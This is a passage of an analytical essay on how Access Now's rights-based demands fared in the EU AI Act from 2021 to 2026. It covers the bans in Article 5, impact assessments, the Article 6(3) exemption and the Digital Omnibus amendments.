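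Even mass surveillance is subject to this test. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026) cites *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that large-scale, indiscriminate interference with privacy violates the Charter unless it is strictly necessary and proportionate. Access Now had relied on the same standard in its submission, so "non-negotiable" cannot mean that rights have no limits. The claim is more defensible if it means that a low risk score does not make a violation lawful and that a company should not judge its own case.

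Ebers (2024) partly backs that version in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, even though the paper was supported by the industry association CCIA Europe and Ebers considers risk-based regulation the right approach to AI. Ebers argues that the AI Act is not risk-based enough because it ignores the benefits of AI, relies on little empirical evidence and uses closed lists that can catch harmless tools. But Ebers also calls a risk-based approach "generally ill-suited" to protecting fundamental rights. Risk analysis usually looks at society as a whole, so a severe harm to a few people can disappear in the average, whereas an activity either violates a person's rights or does not.

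Ebers and Access Now draw opposite conclusions from this. Ebers wants regulators to weigh risks against benefits, as EU law already does for medical devices. Under that approach, the police could argue that catching suspects with facial recognition outweighs everyone else's loss of privacy. Access Now wanted to rule out such trade-offs in advance.

Gasiola and colleagues think that rights and measurements of risk are compatible. They note that courts already assess how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. The difficulty is in how to combine severity with probability. The simplest method is expected risk:

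Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers all such events. A grave harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 0.001 scores 1, and so does a minor harm with a severity of 2 and a probability of 0.5. A regulator who looked only at the score would treat them alike.

Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour a "severity-first" method, which they also find implicit in the AI Act. The regulator first assesses how badly a use of AI would interfere with rights, and only then how likely the interference is. Under this method, no purpose can justify interfering with the core of a right. Access Now's sequence is similar, with bans first and graded safeguards later, but Gasiola and colleagues would also count the costs of regulation.

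### How deep the dispute goes

Access Now and the Commission were closer than the article's title suggests. In the submission, Access Now accepted "a limited application for a risk-based approach as a secondary mechanism", and the Commission intended existing rights law to keep covering all AI. Pavlidis argues that rights and risk also work together in the AI Act, with rights serving as legal thresholds and triggering certain procedures. But in *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit warn that the Act's mixture of product safety and rights protection may deliver too little of both. Besides the bans, Access Now and the Commission mainly disagreed about whether a system outside the high-risk category should face any check designed for AI.

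Who carries out that check may matter more than whether the law calls it a risk assessment or a rights assessment. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever way of measuring risk gives the lowest result. Suppose the shop's software misgenders one customer in 1,000 and 2,000 people pass the screen each day. The chance of an error is 0.1% for each customer, but the chance of at least one error in a day is about 86%. The shop could report the 0.1%, or it could collect hardly any data, observe no errors and report a probability of zero.

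Vargas and De Gregorio see the same problem throughout EU digital law, where companies both create the risks and assess them. They contrast this with medicines, where companies run the trials but public authorities decide whether a drug can be sold.

Access Now's scheme does not fully avoid the problem, because in the submission the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it, so a company could play down threats to rights as easily as risks. Access Now relied on publication and challenges from outsiders to keep companies honest. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators, worker representatives and affected communities get enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. In the article, Access Now went further and asked for assessments "by independent experts and regulators" before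 and during use. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but it would create much more work for regulators whom Access Now had described as under-resourced.

Small firms would have extra work too, and Access Now did not estimate how much in either document. Gasiola and colleagues write that measuring risk thoroughly can involve going through huge numbers of user records, testing the system extensively and tracing harms far downstream. They expect small and medium-sized companies to find the costs especially hard to absorb. Access Now proposed free-standing national centres to help these firms, but did not say how large the centres would have to be or who would pay for them.

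The burden on companies depends mostly on how short an assessment could be. If the maker of a spam filter could write one page explaining why the filter threatens nobody's rights, the burden would be small, but the page would serve much the same purpose as the risk screening that Access Now criticised. It would still have the advantage of being public and open to challenge. If every assessment had to meet the full list of criteria, with regular updates and a complaints procedure, large companies could afford it far more easily than smaller competitors.

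## What became of Access Now's demands in the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

In early 2021, Access Now and 61 other organisations wrote to the Commission asking for red lines in the coming law, and 116 members of the European Parliament supported the request. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by the police in public spaces. The White Paper had proposed no bans, so Access Now got what it wanted on the principle of red lines.

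For everything else, the Commission kept the risk-based approach. It replaced the White Paper's two criteria with Annex III, a list of high-risk uses under eight headings, including education, employment, policing and migration. AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts, also counted as high-risk. For some other systems, including chatbots and deepfakes, the only new duty was to tell people that AI was being used.

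### Access Now's response to the proposal

In its August 2021 submission, Access Now called the proposal a "workable framework" that needed "significant modifications". This was milder than its attack on the White Paper, and it had also reduced its demands. In June 2020 it had wanted a human rights impact assessment for every system that the law did not ban, and a register of all AI and ADM systems in the public sector. Now it asked for assessments and register entries only for high-risk systems.

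That was a large concession, because Access Now's main disagreement with the Commission, apart from the bans, had been over checks on systems outside the high-risk category. Access Now did not explain the change. The most likely reason is tactical, since amending a proposal is much easier than replacing it.

Access Now got much less of what it wanted on bans. The proposed ban on remote biometric identification applied only to the police and only to live identification. It also had exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Access Now pointed out that the ban would not cover Clearview AI, probably the best-known facial recognition company, because the company identifies people only from existing images. It also argued that exceptions defeat the purpose of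 a ban, because if cameras are in place and the police may sometimes switch on the identification software, people at a protest cannot know whether it is running. This is a strong argument, because that uncertainty can deter people from protesting however rarely the police use the exceptions.

Access Now's other main complaint was that the proposal placed nearly all the duties on providers and few on deployers, which it called "users". A provider cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use its system. The planned EU database, where providers would list high-risk systems, had the same problem. A university applicant could learn from it that a program for selecting students was on sale in the EU, but not which universities used it.

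### From the joint statement to the final law

On 30 November 2021, 114 organisations published a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which Access Now had helped to draft. It repeated most of the submission's demands and made those on redress more specific. It called for a right to an explanation of decisions made with the help of AI, a right to a remedy, and a right for public interest organisations to file complaints that regulators would have to investigate. The coalition also wanted all AI systems, whatever their level of risk, to be subject to duties on accessibility for people with disabilities and on disclosing energy use and emissions.

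Parliament's lead committees published their draft amendments in April 2022. In *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, Access Now welcomed a ban on predictive policing aimed at individuals, a right to complain, and a requirement that public authorities register the high-risk systems they used. The committees left out impact assessments by deployers and a ban on emotion recognition. The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 did ban emotion recognition in education, at work, in policing and in migration.

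The member states had adopted their own position in December 2022. A year later, they and Parliament reached a deal that kept the ban on emotion recognition only for education and work. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023) attributed the loss of the ban in the other two contexts to pressure from member states. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

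Access Now's main demands fared as follows. Article numbers are those of the Act.

| Subject | Access Now's demand, August 2021 | Proposal, April 2021 | Act as amended, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Ban in public spaces for everyone, live or from recordings | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Similar ban and exceptions, with prior authorisation (Article 5); use on recordings is high-risk |
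| Emotion recognition | Full ban | High-risk for police and border authorities; otherwise a duty to inform people | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5); otherwise high-risk |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on inferring traits such as gender, race or political orientation | Duty to inform people | Ban on inferring race, beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for police (Article 5) |
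| Predictive policing | Ban | High-risk | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits (Article 5) |
| Impact assessments | All deployers of high-risk systems | No new duty | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems (Article 27) |
| Public register | All uses of high-risk systems, with the impact assessments | High-risk systems on the market, entered by providers | Also uses by public authorities, but police and migration entries are secret (Article 49) |
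| Duties on deployers | More duties, above all impact assessments | Follow instructions, check input data, keep logs, report serious incidents | Also assign competent people to oversee the system, and inform workers and people subject to its decisions (Article 26) |
| Redress | Complaints and reasoned decisions | None | Complaints to regulators (Article 85) and explanations of significant decisions (Article 86) |
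| Adding new bans | Criteria for bans and a quicker procedure than a new law | None | Yearly review by the Commission (Article 112), but a new ban needs a new law |

Access Now also won some smaller points. The final ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as public authorities. The proposal had defined biometric data as data that can identify a unique person, and Access Now had warned that companies could escape the rules by using heart rate or gait. Legislators removed the identification requirement from the definition. But they kept the harm requirement in the ban on manipulation, which Access Now had wanted removed because it considered manipulating people wrong in itself.

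The AI Act's impact assessment requirement is stricter but narrower than what Access Now asked for in 2021. Access Now would have accepted a data protection impact assessment where the GDPR already required one. Article 27 requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, but most private companies do not have to carry one out. For example, an employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants is exempt unless it is a public body or provides public services. According to *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition analysis published by Amnesty International, civil society organisations have no legally binding way to contribute to the impact assessments. Access Now had wanted the people affected to be able to contest them.

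### Exceptions for police, migration and national security

The Act is weakest where Access Now most wanted bans. Article 5 lets the police use live facial recognition in public to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow this, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use, within 24 hours in urgent cases. These conditions limit abuse, but protesters still cannot tell whether facial recognition is running.

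The ban on predictive policing has a similar gap. Police may not rely solely on a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime, but they may use software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. They may also predict where crimes will happen, although Access Now had asked for a ban on this too. Such predictions don't name anyone, but they can lead police to send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

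The AI Act classifies AI lie detectors at the EU's borders as high-risk but does not ban them, so a system like iBorderCTRL could return if it met the requirements. Police and migration authorities must register most of their high-risk systems, but only in a part of the database that the public cannot see. The coalition objected in its 2024 assessment that people would be unable to find out whether an authority was using such a system. Secrecy about a particular investigation can be reasonable, but hiding that a police force owns a certain kind of software is much harder to justify.

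Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's large migration and security databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which Access Now co-leads, criticised that delay in *A dangerous precedent*. The 2030 deadline is still an improvement on the 2021 proposal, which would have exempted most of those databases already in use.

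### Gender recognition

Gender is not among the traits in the Act's ban on biometric categorisation, so gender recognition remains legal. It is less clear whether the Act treats it as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that infer "sensitive or protected" attributes from biometric data, which could include gender because EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex. But the Act's preamble explains this category by referring to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which includes neither sex nor gender.

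On the narrower reading, the clothes shop that guesses its customers' gender only has to tell them it does this, under Article 50. Access Now rejected this remedy in 2021 because the harm does not come from people being unaware of the system. A trans customer who reads a notice at the door may still see an advertisement meant for the wrong gender.

### Access Now's verdict on the Act

On the day Parliament approved the Act, Access Now issued a press release calling it a failure for human rights, a win for industry and the police, and "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation". Leufer said that EU officials had "set the lowest bar possible". Access Now objected to the exceptions for police, migration and national security, and to Article 6(3), a late addition that it called "a glaring loophole".

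Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if its provider decides that it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to Access Now's account of the December 2023 deal, industry and governments lobbied for this exemption, and Parliament's legal service gave a negative opinion on it. Denmark and 13 other states had asked the Commission in 2020 to keep the high-risk category small.

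The filter creates the conflict of interest that Access Now predicted in February 2021, because the company that sells a system decides whether the strictest rules apply to it. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a provider cannot use the filter for software that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics.

Access Now gives little credit for what changed after 2021. The 2021 proposal gave people no way to complain and did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch, which had campaigned for many of the same changes, described the new safeguards as "big wins" weakened by major loopholes. AlgorithmWatch's description is a fairer summary of the table, although Access Now's harsher verdict is justified for policing and migration.

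### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties applied, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it presented as simplification. The proposed changes included deleting Article 49(2), which requires providers that use the Article 6(3) filter to register the exempted system in the public database.

Access Now and more than 50 other organisations opposed the deletion in *A call to EU legislators* (2026). They argued that regulators would no longer know how many companies had exempted themselves, or notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also argued, persuasively, that dropping the duty would save companies far too little to justify losing this information, since the Commission itself had estimated the saving at about €100 per company.

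The signatories succeeded in part. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the duty to register because registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons for the exemption or list the member states where the system is on sale. They still have to document their reasoning and give it to national authorities on request. Outsiders can therefore see that a company has claimed an exemption, but they have less information to challenge it with. The comparison between member states that the signatories had in mind is also harder without the list of countries.

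The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The main reason given in the Omnibus for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Access Now had warned in 2021 that the proposal relied too heavily on private standards bodies, but it was concerned about industry influence, not delay.

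Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the program's design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The EU can thus extend the list of bans fairly quickly when the political will exists, but this extension required a full legislative procedure. European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that legislators had inserted the bans at the last minute, while emotion recognition against migrants remained legal.

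Access Now opposed the Omnibus as a whole. After Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, Access Now, EDRi, Amnesty International and others jointly asked them to reject it, arguing that the Omnibus would encourage industry to reopen laws it disliked. Parliament and the Council approved the text in June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

### How much influence Access Now had

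In its August 2021 submission, Access Now credited the bans in Article 5 to the coalition's letter and the 116 members of Parliament. The timing is consistent with that, but others had asked for red lines earlier. The Commission's expert group had recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens in June 2019, and a draft of the White Paper had considered suspending facial recognition in public spaces. Hidvégi sat on the expert group, so Access Now may have had some influence there too.

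The EU's data protection authorities also made many of the coalition's demands. In their joint opinion on the proposal, they called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces and a ban on most emotion recognition. Access Now took much of the wording of its own proposed ban from them. The Commission must by law consult these authorities on proposals that affect personal data, so their opinion probably carried more weight than a campaign group's submission. Even so, legislators rejected the general ban.

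Several changes that Access Now wanted first appeared in Parliament's draft of April 2022. Access Now described them as in line with the joint statement, but this agreement doesn't show that the statement caused the changes. The evidence of influence is somewhat better for impact assessments. The coalition asked for them in November 2021, Parliament's draft left them out, and the final Act included them after two more years of campaigning. AlgorithmWatch attributed this to "the intense advocacy efforts of civil society organizations". AlgorithmWatch, as one of those organisations, had an interest in claiming success, but the sequence of events suggests that the coalition had at least some influence.

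The December 2020 report is much harder to connect to the Act. Access Now's submission cites its reply to the White Paper and its February 2021 article, but not the report. Neither the joint statement nor Access Now's comments on Parliament's draft and the final law mention it. The report also repeats demands that Access Now had made in its June 2020 submission, so a provision that matches them could just as easily have come from that submission.

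The report may have influenced the Act if some of the officials who took part in its roundtables later worked on the legislation. Outsiders cannot check this because the roundtables were held under the Chatham House rule.
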